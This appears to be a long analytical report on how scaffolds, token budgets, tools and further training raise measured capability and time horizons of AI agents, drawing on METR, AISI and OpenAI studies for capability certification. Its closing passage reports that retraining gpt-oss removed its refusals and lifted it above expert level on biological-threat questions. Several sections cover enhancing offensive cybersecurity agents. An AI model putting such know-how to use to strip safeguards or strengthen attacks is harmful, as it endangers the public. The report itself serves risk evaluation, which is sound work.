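Luck may explain part of the difference. Even in the minimal scaffold, GPT-5.6 Sol finished one run with $11.3 million and went bankrupt around day 190 in two others. But the number of turns dropped for both models, which suggests that the scaffolds changed how the agents worked. The minimal scaffold also had an advantage because its makers designed it for this benchmark, though someone trying to get the most out of a model would do the same. An evaluator who assumed the developer's product was the strongest available set-up would have underestimated both models.

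Doubts about a scaffold can also make a poor result hard to interpret. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the research questions of two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days and $3,000 of model use to write a paper, which one of the original authors then graded. These reviewers clearly rejected both of the agents' papers. The agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold, and the researchers had to fix a bug in it that affected Anthropic's reasoning models. Many of the coauthors thought a better scaffold or model might have improved the results.

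Agents in pilot runs committed to an approach too early, so the researchers added a rule to the set-up for the main runs. An agent could not start writing for the first 48 hours unless a subagent judged that it had explored enough. The rule did not fix the problem in at least one run, where an agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours.

Kirgis and colleagues then repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and saw nearly all the same failures, so a fault specific to OpenClaw probably doesn't explain them. But the repeat covered only one paper and changed both the model and the scaffold, so it can't isolate the effect of either. Both scaffolds are also general-purpose, and a scaffold built for research might do better.

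### Why do some models gain so much more than others?

None of these studies varied the possible causes one at a time, so any explanation is partly guesswork. For o1-preview, the most likely cause is that it was a new type of model. METR had developed its existing scaffolds with models that did not reason at length before answering. It originally built Triframe for o1-preview, and the METR researcher who compared the scaffolds in 2026 thinks it suits reasoning models in general. Later reasoning models could be tested with Triframe from the start, so they no longer stood to gain from a later switch to it. The first model of the next new type could have a similarly large gap, and evaluators would have no earlier models of that type to help them estimate it.

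Fixing a faulty set-up can also produce a large gain. In the 2024 study, METR tried an agent based on LangChain's version of ReAct, a different program from the ReAct scaffold it uses now. The agent performed very poorly until METR added code to shorten long outputs and stop commands that ran for too long. Even then, it and another public agent, AutoGPT, did noticeably worse than METR's basic scaffold with the same model. The size of the gain from such a repair mostly reflects how bad the fault was, so gains over a weak baseline are weak evidence of how much a carefully tested agent could still improve. METR tries out agents on a development set before measuring a horizon, which should remove many such faults.

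Training probably explains much of the rest. The raw GPT-4 and the June 2023 release ran in the same basic scaffold, yet the release completed six times as many tasks. Once a model has learned in training to use tools, make plans and recover from errors, a prompt telling it to do these things adds less. This would explain why Opus 4.5 did about as well in ReAct's bare loop as in Claude Code. It would also mean that the large gains of 2024 are a poor guide to how much a new scaffold would help a current model of a familiar type.

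GPT-5 fits this explanation less well, because it is much newer than GPT-4 but still seems to do better with Triframe's advisers and raters than in a plain loop. This may be partly because Triframe calls the model many times before each action, and so uses more computation on each decision.

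## How much does a larger token budget raise the measured horizon?

An evaluator can also keep the same scaffold and give the agent a larger token budget. On narrow cybersecurity tasks, a budget 20 times larger made the best models' horizon about seven times longer, but on METR's software tasks, a budget four times larger barely changed the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5. The two tests started from different budgets, and METR's had few tasks long enough to need the extra tokens.

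### Why a cap hits long tasks first

Longer tasks take more steps, and every step uses tokens. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has measured how fast the need grows. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, compares the fewest tokens with which any agent solved a task with the time the task takes a skilled person. The data cover 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 cybersecurity tasks. In both sets the relationship is roughly a power law,

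tokens needed = k × t^a

where t is the human time, k is a constant and the exponent a is about 0.7 to 1.0. A task that takes a person ten times as long therefore needs between five and ten times as many tokens.

AISI also gives round figures of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long task. The exponent implies that an hour-long task should need at most 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task. The round figures rise faster than that, so they are only loose orders of magnitude.

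The exponent could be off in either direction. It may look too high because agents solve short tasks many times, which gives them more chances at a success that uses unusually few tokens. But the runs also had limited token budgets, so the data leave out any success that would have needed more tokens, which makes the exponent look too low. Individual tasks also vary a lot. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that experts' difficulty ratings for coding tasks only weakly predict how many tokens an agent will use.

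A hypothetical agent illustrates how a token cap affects the fitted horizon. With unlimited tokens, it would have a 50% horizon of 16 hours and a slope b of 0.6. Each success uses a million tokens per hour of human time, and the cap is 8 million. The suite has equal numbers of tasks at six lengths.

| Human time | Success with no cap | Success with an 8-million cap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 92% | 92% |
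| 2 hours | 86% | 86% |
| 4 hours | 77% | 77% |
| 8 hours | 65% | 65% |
| 16 hours | 50% | 0% |
| 32 hours | 35% | 0% |

Fitting a logistic curve to the capped results gives a 50% horizon of about 6.5 hours instead of 16. The agent's ability hasn't changed, but the cap ends every run on a 16-hour task halfway through. The 80% horizon stays at about 3.2 hours because the cap doesn't affect the shorter tasks and makes the fitted curve steeper. A cap of 2 million tokens would lower the 50% horizon to 2.4 hours and the 80% horizon to 1.8. In practice, runs on the same task need different numbers of tokens, so a cap also ends some runs on shorter tasks, and the 80% horizon starts to fall at a larger cap than in this example.

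AISI recommends reporting a capability curve, which plots measured performance against the compute an agent may use. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget tested, the score understates what the model could do with more compute.

### AISI's results on cybersecurity tasks

Before late 2025, agents gained little from a larger token budget. They lost track of what they had done or failed to recover from mistakes, and their success rates levelled off early. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 report on joint work with the security company Irregular, found that this had changed. AISI gave models up to 50 million tokens per attempt, along with a tool that condensed the record of earlier steps to fit in the model's context. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Around 8% of the tasks were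 solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, and newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones.

The July report converts such gains into time horizons at an 80% success rate. At the current frontier, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lifted the horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. One recent model's horizon rose from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours. Newer models gained more, so the trend also became steeper. AISI found that horizons for models released over the past year grew about 60% faster when measured at 50 million tokens. It had earlier estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months at 2.5 million tokens. A 60% steeper trend would shorten that to about 2.9 months, though the two estimates cover different sets of models.

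The power law implies that a budget 20 times larger would have let agents complete tasks at least 20 times as long if tokens had been the only obstacle. The horizons rose only six- or sevenfold, so the models failed many of the longer tasks for other reasons.

The 14-hour figure is less certain than the direction of the change. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports that the longest task in the suite is 12 hours and that only six tasks are eight hours or more. Unless AISI has since added longer ones, a 14-hour horizon is an extrapolation. AISI keeps the 2.5-million-token cap for its regular trend partly because the suite has so few long tasks. Without the cap, the best models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon.

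The May results also show that the power law can fail badly for a single model. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt with only 2.5 million tokens, so the cap could lower its measured horizon only by cutting off runs on shorter tasks.

Another reason to think the sevenfold gain is somewhat too large is that AISI estimated its horizons from censored runs. It counted a run as a failure at a given budget if the agent had not succeeded by that point. An agent that knew it had only 2.5 million tokens might have worked more efficiently and solved more tasks.

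An outside group measured a gain of similar size. According to The Decoder, Lyptus Research found that raising the token budget from 2 million to 10 million increased the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex on cybersecurity tasks from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours, a 3.4-fold gain.

Longer exercises need even more tokens. An expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete one of AISI's tests, a 32-step exercise on a simulated company network, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports gains of up to 59% on such exercises when the budget rose from 10 million to 100 million tokens, with no sign of levelling off.

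### Which benchmarks keep rising?

Cybersecurity might be a special case, so McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models on five benchmarks from other fields for *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. The models were three generations each of Anthropic's Claude Opus and OpenAI's GPT-5 series, released between May 2025 and March 2026. They also reused AISI's data on two cybersecurity tests, for a total of 12 models and seven benchmarks. The researchers all work at AISI, so their results are not independent of the institute's own reports.

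Every model in the main experiment ran in the same simple ReAct-style scaffold, with three changes meant to help it use a long run. First, its token budget was well above the usual one. Second, when its context filled up, a summary written by the model replaced the earlier steps (context compaction). Third, it could submit up to 999 answers per run, and after each one it received a prompt to refine its work or try a substantially different approach. The run ended early if the model kept giving essentially the same answer.

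The table shows how much the average score rose between the largest budget that published tests normally use and the budget in this study. The budget increases differ greatly in size, so the fifth column converts each gain into points per tenfold increase in tokens. The last column shows whether each curve is still rising by the researchers' own threshold, which is a rate of at least one point per tenfold increase over the final doubling of tokens.

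| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested budget | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase | Models still rising at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 | Mostly the newer ones |
| TerminalBench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 | All six |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 | One or two, depending on feedback |
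| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 | Some |
| HealthBench Hard (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 | None |
| AISI's narrow cybersecurity tasks | – | 50 million | – | – | All ten |
| AISI's 32-step network exercise | – | 100 million | – | – | Three of five |

SWE-Bench Pro has little headroom beyond the usual budgets, as McFadyen and colleagues say. They say the same of TerminalBench, the other software benchmark, but it gained so few points mainly because its budget rose by little more than a third. Per tenfold increase in budget, it was improving almost as fast as FrontierMath. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, and gains varied greatly between models.

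The researchers suggest that extra tokens help when a task lets an agent search, use tools and check its own work. This explanation fits most of the table. A model can run a program to see whether it works, but has no similar way to check medical advice. The explanation fits Humanity's Last Exam less well, because the models improved a good deal there without tools, helped by their many submissions.

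A flat curve may also reflect the scaffold. On SWE-Bench Pro, FrontierMath and HealthBench, at least 92% of the unsuccessful runs ended because the model had started to repeat its answers, and few ran out of tokens. A scaffold that pushed the model to try new ideas might have used the rest of the budget.

Newer models usually scored higher at the largest budgets, mainly because they solved harder tasks and solved them more consistently. They also used fewer tokens per solved task on four of the six benchmarks in this analysis. Their capability curves can therefore differ in shape from older models' curves, so the gain from a larger budget on an older model may be a poor estimate of the gain on a newer one.

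### Help that real users may lack

The main experiment tested each model under two conditions. In one, the model was told after each answer whether it was correct, and in the other it was told only that the answer had been saved. The researchers counted a run as a success if any answer was correct.

Feedback made the biggest difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where repeated submissions added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without. On SWE-Bench Pro, they added 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. On the other three benchmarks, feedback had no statistically significant effect on whether a model eventually succeeded.

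Someone who asks a model an open question usually can't tell it whether its answer is right, because they don't know the answer themselves. McFadyen and colleagues consider such feedback realistic where an outside check already exists, as with formal proofs or running code. Even in software, a model may get less feedback in practice than it did on SWE-Bench Pro, where the feedback came from the benchmark's own tests. A customer who wants a new feature may have no tests for it yet.

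The condition without feedback also overstates the models' performance, because a run counts as a success if any one of its answers is right, whereas a user would have to pick out the right one. When the researchers scored only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks, though not on SWE-Bench Pro. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one.

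Splitting a fixed token budget into ten short attempts instead of one long one raised the share of solved tasks by 19 points on Humanity's Last Exam and by 28 on HealthBench, but by only 3 to 6 on the other three benchmarks. These figures again assume that someone can recognize the correct attempt. Newer models gained less from splitting, and three of them did better on FrontierMath with one long attempt.

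The cybersecurity runs also gave the model feedback when it completed a task. This is realistic when success is obvious to whoever achieves it, but for a certificate, an evaluator should include the feedback only if the people who will use or misuse the system would have it.

### METR's results on software tasks

A larger token budget added much less to the horizon in METR's check on Opus 4.5. The scaffold comparison had given the model 8 million tokens in Claude Code. The researcher plotted the agent's score against tokens used, counting unfinished runs as failures, and the curve had not clearly levelled off, which suggested that the budget was too small. METR repeated the measurement with 32 million tokens, and the preliminary horizon barely changed.

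This result is a reason to be cautious about censored curves in general. The curve up to 8 million tokens suggested that a larger budget would bring further gains, but actually raising the budget did not. The agent could see how many tokens it had left, so it may have paced itself and used more tokens on the same work when its budget was larger. AISI's comparison of 2.5 million with 50 million tokens also relies on censoring.

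An earlier test gave a similar result. In November 2025, METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens per attempt, the largest budget METR had used until then. The model's 50% horizon was about 2 hours 40 minutes, and tokens beyond the first 5 million helped only modestly. Part of the budget went to overhead, because the interface METR had to use increased the number of tokens the scaffold needed for each action.

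METR's chart for this test also contains direct evidence that agents respond to their budgets. Some models' scores jump at the end, when the models get a reminder to submit before their tokens run out. If the reminder had come earlier, some of those successes would have appeared at a lower budget.

*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems on four benchmarks and found that every system kept improving from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, with diminishing returns. Beyond the range where extra tokens helped most, giving an agent more tokens helped no more than using those tokens for independent attempts and keeping the best one. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), by contrast, accuracy on coding tasks rose slightly from the cheapest runs to somewhat more expensive ones and then stopped rising. In the expensive runs, agents repeatedly viewed and edited the same files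 far more often. However, that study doesn't measure the effect of a higher token cap, because it compares runs that happened to differ in cost, and a run often becomes expensive because the agent is already stuck.

### Why do the results differ so much?

| Measured by | Tasks | Model | Budget (tokens) | Success level | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Cybersecurity | Current frontier | 2.5 million to 50 million | 80% | About 2 hours to 14 hours |
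| AISI | Cybersecurity | One recent model | 2.5 million to 50 million | 80% | About 40 minutes to 4 hours |
| Lyptus Research | Cybersecurity | GPT-5.3 Codex | 2 million to 10 million | 50% | 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours |
| METR | Software | Opus 4.5 in Claude Code | 8 million to 32 million | 50% | Barely changed |

METR increased the token budget by less than AISI did, but that explains only part of the gap between their results. If each doubling of the budget multiplied the horizon by the same factor throughout AISI's range, quadrupling the budget would multiply the frontier horizon by about 2.5. METR would probably have noticed a change of that size.

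The success level doesn't help explain it either. In the worked example, a cap lowered the 50% horizon more than the 80% horizon, so METR's 50% measure should have been more sensitive.

Opus 4.5 seems able to use more tokens. It was one of the ten models whose scores were still rising at 50 million tokens on AISI's cybersecurity tasks, and one of the six whose scores were still rising at 10 million on TerminalBench.

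The starting budget matters more. AISI and Lyptus began at 2 to 2.5 million tokens, which is low enough to cut off many runs that were going well. METR began at 8 million, past the point where GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had nearly stopped improving, and its suite had few tasks on which extra tokens could have helped. The philosopher Toby Ord explains in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025) that METR tries to find the best performance a model can reach at any cost, so it runs its agents well beyond the point where more tokens make much difference.

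Early stopping may also explain part of the gap. A higher cap doesn't help an agent that submits its work early, as Opus 4.5 sometimes did in Claude Code. McFadyen and colleagues prompted their agents to continue after every answer, whereas METR raised the cap and let the agent decide when it had finished. Running Opus 4.5 on METR's tasks with both a larger budget and a prompt to continue would show how much of the gap comes from early stopping.

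METR's result therefore applies to a model with a horizon of about five hours, on a suite with few longer tasks. It probably doesn't extend to models that can do a week of work. By AISI's power law, a 40-hour task needs 13 to 40 times as many tokens as a one-hour task. If the one-hour task takes a million tokens, a budget of 8 million would run out before any attempt at the 40-hour task was finished. AISI cites a software example, MirrorCode, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch. One recent model used up to a billion tokens on it to make progress that would have taken an engineer weeks and that earlier models could not make.

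### What do long runs cost?

AISI reported in March that attempts limited to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Irregular's attempts, which were limited to 1,000 steps instead, cost from under $1 to nearly $100. Testing is expensive mainly because it takes many attempts. Five runs at each of the 71 cybersecurity tasks in McFadyen and colleagues' data would cost about $3,600 at AISI's average, which any regulator could afford. Running a whole suite with a budget of a billion tokens per attempt would cost far more.

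Ord is more worried about the cost of peak performance. Using a METR chart, Ord divided the spending needed to reach a given horizon by the length of that horizon. For GPT-5, this came to about $13 per hour of human work at a 45-minute horizon and $120 at two hours, which is also Ord's figure for the hourly cost of a software engineer. For o3, it was $350 at its full horizon of an hour and a half. If this pattern continued, models would at first be too expensive to use at their longest horizons.

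These figures are probably too high. Ord points out that METR estimated the OpenAI prices from those of an older model, which could make them several times too high. The method also divides the spending limit for an attempt by the horizon, although many attempts finish well below the limit. AISI's average, for example, was $10, against a maximum of nearly $60.

Irregular proposes a measure called cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. It is high at very small budgets, where almost nothing succeeds, then falls, and eventually rises again as the extra tokens go to runs that will fail anyway. AISI suggests using the lowest point to choose a budget. This is sensible for someone buying work from an agent, but a certificate has to reflect what the system can do, and a task may become solvable only at a budget well past that point. In AISI's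 own illustration, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. If every run used its full budget, a success would take an average of 40 million tokens at the lower limit and 167 million at the higher one. Cost per success would therefore favor the lower limit, even though the model succeeds six times as often at the higher one.

Whether a certificate should count a success that few people could afford depends on the harm the certificate is meant to prevent. If one success could do serious damage, the budget that matters is the richest likely misuser's. If the concern is that AI will replace workers, a run that costs more than the worker matters much less. McFadyen and colleagues draw a similar distinction between what well-funded groups could do, as shown by high budgets, and what nearly everyone could do, as shown by low ones.

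As token prices fall, users can afford larger budgets. If the price per token halved every year, a user who could afford 50 million tokens when the certificate was issued could afford 200 million two years later.

The cost of human labor is a useful ceiling on the token budget. METR (2026) notes that a time horizon doesn't fully specify how many tokens an agent may use. This matters mainly if the agent is still improving when it costs as much as a person. At Ord's rate of $120 an hour, 24 hours of human work costs $2,880. AISI's most expensive attempt cost about 2% of that, so its 50-million-token results should count under almost any view of what is affordable. At the same price per token, a billion-token attempt would cost less than $1,200.

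For some tasks, though, running experiments costs more than tokens. In the same note, METR had agents try to speed up the training of a small language model, with continuous access to powerful computers for experiments. The experiments made up around 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs. For that kind of work, plotting capability against tokens alone would leave out most of what an evaluator or misuser would have to pay.

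## How much can new tools and further training add to a finished model?

Anyone with enough access to a finished model can also give it new tools or train it further. A 2023 survey found that most such techniques improved benchmark scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Newer measurements on agents range from no clear gain to a large one, and the size of the gain seems to depend mostly on how much agent training the model already had.

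### Five kinds of enhancement

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed ways to improve a model after its initial training, which they call post-training enhancements. They sort them into five kinds:

- **Tools:** teaching the model to use something like a web browser or a calculator.
- **Prompting:** changing the text the model receives, for instance by adding solved examples.
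- **Scaffolding:** programs that structure the model's reasoning and pass information between copies of it.
- **Solution choice:** generating several answers and picking one to submit.
- **Data:** producing more or better examples for fine-tuning, which is further training on a relatively small data set.

The kinds overlap. Teaching a model to use a tool often takes fine-tuning, and many scaffolds also generate several candidate answers.

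### Measuring gains in training compute

Ten extra points on a mathematics test and ten on a general knowledge quiz may be very different achievements. To compare enhancements, Davidson and colleagues convert each improvement into the extra training compute that would have produced it. They call the result the compute-equivalent gain and define it in four steps:

1. Measure the performance p of a model trained with compute C, without the enhancement.
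2. Measure its performance p* with the enhancement.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute the model would have needed to reach p* without the enhancement.
4. Divide C′ by C.

If an enhanced model does as well as a plain one trained with five times the compute, the gain is 5.

Davidson and colleagues searched published results, without running new experiments, for cases where a small model with an enhancement beat a larger model without it. Assuming performance rises with compute, the larger model's training compute divided by the smaller one's is a lower bound on the gain from the enhancement.

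For example, they estimated the gain for Toolformer, a model with about 6 billion parameters that was fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and two other tools. Its base model took about 1.5 × 10^22 arithmetic operations to train, while OpenAI's much larger GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10^23. Toolformer beat GPT-3 on benchmarks of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about dates, so its gain there was more than 20. It showed no significant improvement on translation, although one of its tools was a translator.

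The fine-tuning used about 262 million tokens. At roughly six operations per parameter for each token, that comes to about 10^19 operations, or around 0.1% of the compute used in the original training.

The table gives one example of each kind from the survey.

| Kind | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
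| Prompting | Chain of thought (asking the model to reason step by step) | About 9 or more on several benchmarks | None | Up to 10 times |
| Scaffolding | LATS (an agent that searches a tree of possible actions) | Over 10 on a coding benchmark | None | About 80 times |
| Solution choice | A second model rates 100 answers and submits the best | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 times |
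| Data | Minerva (fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers) | About 5 on science, over 67 on hard mathematics | About 10% | Unchanged |

Most of the surveyed techniques had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute, and sometimes less than 0.01%. Davidson and colleagues put the compute cost of training GPT-4 at about $50 million, so these shares would be worth $500,000 and $5,000. The figures leave out human labor, which can be substantial. For one technique, people had to judge 800,000 reasoning steps, which would take over 1,100 hours at five seconds each.

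### Problems with the 2023 estimates

The survey's numbers come from papers presenting new techniques, and the researchers had an incentive to choose benchmarks on which their techniques did well. Davidson and colleagues also generally kept the highest gain they could calculate for each benchmark. The largest figure in their table, over 3,900, is for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. It is based on how often human raters preferred the model's answers, which is what the training had optimized. On many other language benchmarks, InstructGPT did no better than GPT-3.

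Some of the comparisons also used weak baselines. The estimate of 9 for chain of thought relies on Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had too little training data for its size. Scaling up therefore helped less than it should have, which made the prompt seem equivalent to a larger increase in compute. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the calculation with models that were probably better trained, the gain was only 1.2 to 2 on seven benchmarks. On an eighth, the larger model did worse than the smaller one without the prompt, so the calculation gave a meaningless answer. The new benchmarks involved less mathematics, which may explain part of the drop from 9.

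The same problem is more extreme when extra compute barely improves a score, because even a modest improvement is then equivalent to an enormous amount of compute. Extrapolating from Minerva's results on a hard mathematics benchmark gives a gain of 1.2 million, and Davidson and colleagues themselves find some of these estimates implausible.

Other errors make the estimated gains too low. Many of the figures are lower bounds, and the method can't measure the value of a scaffold that lets a model do something no bare model can do, such as run code and respond to the results. This matters for time horizons because long tasks usually require that ability.

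A compute-equivalent gain of 5 doesn't mean a time horizon five times as long. If, hypothetically, ten times as much training compute tripled a model's horizon, a gain of 5 would only about double it.

### Do the gains add up?

If enhancements kept their full value when combined, a handful of them would improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by millions. Davidson and colleagues suspect diminishing returns but found few papers that reported results for techniques both alone and combined. One exception was the paper on AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for competitive programming. DeepMind added six techniques one after another to a billion-parameter model, and the share of problems it solved rose from 6.7% to 12.2%. Three of the steps raised the score, and the other three lowered it slightly.

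In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* (March 2024), Lifland, Becker and Campos tried to estimate how fast the combined gain grows. They did the work for SaferAI, which wanted to assess how much more dangerous a model could become after its weights were released or stolen. Anyone who has the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, can run and modify the model. The forecast covers techniques that need at most 10% of the original training compute and make each use of the model at most 100 times more expensive.

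Lifland and colleagues first adjusted each published gain to fit an imagined average task. For example, they put the gain from WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 with a web browser, at about 20 on question answering. They judged that it would help with roughly two of five important kinds of task, so they multiplied 20 by two-fifths to get 8. When two techniques of the same kind overlapped, they shrank the smaller gain by raising it to a power below 1. They gave Toolformer's gain of 7 an exponent of 0.3 because its tools resemble WebGPT's, so it raised the total for tools only from 9 to 16.

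They then sorted the totals for the five kinds from largest (C0) to smallest (C4) and combined them as

total gain = C0 × C1^0.6 × C2^0.36 × C3^0.216 × C4^0.13

where each exponent is 0.6 times the one before. Their latest totals were 169 for data, 161 for solution choice, 45 for prompting, 44 for scaffolding and 16 for tools. Put into the formula, these give about 45,000. With a constant of 0.3 instead of 0.6, the result is about 1,200, and with 0.8 it is about 2.4 million. Lifland and colleagues chose 0.6 largely by intuition.

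Lifland and colleagues estimate that the combined gain from new tools and further training rose about tenfold a year, but constants between 0.3 and 0.8 in their calculation give anything from fourfold to fortyfold. They ask readers not to take the tenfold figure too seriously, and describe the write-up as background for planned experiments, with a lot of guesswork in it.

Even a precise version of this trend would not quite suit a certificate, because the trend draws on results from many models, while a certificate covers one model that stays the same as techniques improve. Gains on a single model probably run out at some point. Lifland and colleagues point out that it would be practically impossible to enhance GPT-2 until it matched GPT-4 at competitive programming. They tentatively recommend that future work focus on performance itself rather than on compute-equivalent gains.

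In one case, two gains did seem to combine fully. On a question-answering benchmark, ReAct alone gave a gain of about 4x and LATS alone about 400x, while the two together gave about 1,850x. But all three numbers are extrapolated from the scores of just two models.

More recent work on agents suggests that training and scaffolding often substitute for each other. *AgentSpec* (2026) trained agents in simulated environments with reinforcement learning, which strengthens behavior that earns a reward. This improved the bare model, but adding a structured memory afterwards did not consistently help further. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) found that extra structure, such as separate planners or teams of workers, often made strong coding agents worse at machine-learning tasks. A likely reason, as with Opus 4.5 in ReAct and Claude Code, is that training had already taught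 these models what a scaffold would add. An evaluator who multiplied the gain from a new scaffold by the gain from fine-tuning would probably overestimate their combined effect.

### What has further training added since 2023?

The largest recorded gain since the survey probably came from training models to reason at length. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* compares OpenAI's o1 with GPT-4o, the model it was probably built from. On a benchmark of difficult science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much training compute to match o1. Across several benchmarks and pairs of models, the central estimate is about 10 times, with a range from 1 to 100. The reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the training compute. About half of the gain (on a logarithmic scale) seems to come from the training itself and half from the longer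 reasoning it makes possible, though this split is estimated from Anthropic's Claude models and depends on a guess about how they are related.

Better prompts and tools could not have produced this gain in GPT-4o. But current models have already been trained to reason and use tools, so adding either kind of training again should help much less. Tests of fixed models show how much improvement is still possible.

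Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, asked how much an attacker with a small budget and no outside help could improve an agent. They tested Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an open model from Alibaba, on security puzzles from a high school competition. The agent first attempted 54 practice puzzles, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on its 33 successful runs. Five passes through this data improved the model's results on 36 new puzzles, whether it had one attempt at each or several. Ten passes made its answers less varied, so repeated attempts helped less.

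Letting the model rewrite its own prompt after each failure and try again worked better than fine-tuning. With eight hours on one high-end graphics processor, costing less than $36, success rose from 58% to about 81%, a relative increase of more than 40%. If success fell with task length with a slope b of 0.6, this would correspond to a time horizon almost four times as long. But much of the improvement comes from retrying, which an attacker on a live system often can't do.

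OpenAI got much less from a far larger effort. Before releasing the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, the company tried to make the model as dangerous as a well-funded attacker could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) assumed an attacker with millions of dollars of computing time and access to OpenAI's reinforcement learning methods. OpenAI trained the model on 264 security challenges with a terminal and a web browser. Its score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but by less than the margin of error. In simulated networks, it still solved nothing without hints. Imitating a stronger model's successful runs, or choosing the best of several possible actions at each step, added no more than four percentage points. At a slope of 0.6, a rise from 50% to 54% would lengthen the horizon by only about a fifth.

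The browser didn't help much either. The model did not use it in 74% of cases, and it found useful information only 4% of the time. Most failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management and giving up too soon. Wallace and colleagues think the gains were small because gpt-oss had already been trained extensively as an agent. This would also explain why an older model learned so much from 33 examples. However, OpenAI had an interest in a reassuring result, and the researchers acknowledge that their training data were limited and their scaffolds simple.

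Smaller open models can still gain a good deal from agent training. *WEFT* (2026) trained a model with 35 billion parameters to use tools. Adding runs on the same training tasks from two more scaffolds, OpenClaw and Hermes, raised its average score on three agent benchmarks by 9.7 points. The gain was about 13 points on two benchmarks and under 3 on the third.

None of these studies measured a time horizon before and after further training, so the conversions above are rough. They assume that an improvement makes tasks of every length easier by the same amount.

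### Who can make these changes?

Many of the techniques above require access to the model's weights. Users of a hosted model can change the prompts, scaffold, tools and token budget, but not the model itself. Some companies also sell fine-tuning of their hosted models, but customers can use only the methods the company offers.

Users who can reach a model only through its interface can still improve its performance on some tasks. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in a scaffold based on Codex with two nearly identical prompts. The one called stop-and-report raised average scores in all four set-ups of ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, and in seven of eight comparisons on a maze benchmark. The changes on command-line tasks were small and mixed. The better scores also used more tokens, so part of the gain may come from more computation.

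With open weights, an outside company can go much further. Cursor, which makes a code editor, built its coding model on Kimi K2.5, whose weights Moonshot had published. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company first trained the model on a large collection of code and then used reinforcement learning in the same scaffold its customers would use. During the reinforcement learning, the average success rate rose, and so did the share of problems solved in at least one of several attempts. This suggests that training can add new solutions as well as make a model more reliable at what it could already sometimes do. Evaluators could anticipate the gain in reliability by giving the original model many attempts, but that test would miss the new solutions.

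Serious retraining can also take more than 1% of the compute used to train the original model. Cursor later trained Composer 2.5 from the same Moonshot base, and Build Fast with AI's *Cursor Composer 2.5 Review 2026* (2026) reports that Cursor's training accounted for 85% of the model's total compute. If so, Cursor used nearly six times as much compute as Moonshot had. Composer 2.5 ranked third on an index of coding agents, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. A sensible compute limit for the elicitation gap would exclude retraining on that scale.

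Smaller efforts are getting easier, however. Fine-tuning on successful runs takes little compute but often makes a model worse at other kinds of task, while reinforcement learning avoids this but takes much more compute. *PivotRL* (2026) combines the two and comes close to the accuracy of full reinforcement learning on coding tasks with a quarter as many steps of practice. The need for expertise may also become less of a barrier. *PostTrainBench* (2026) gives AI agents a base model and ten hours on one graphics processor, and tests how well they can fine-tune it themselves.

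People with the weights can also remove a model's refusals. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it declined to answer. After OpenAI trained it to comply and to use a browser, it scored above the human expert baseline. Testing only the released model would have badly understated what it could do for someone willing to retrain it. In the cybersecurity tests, gpt-oss never refused, so refusals did not lower its scores.

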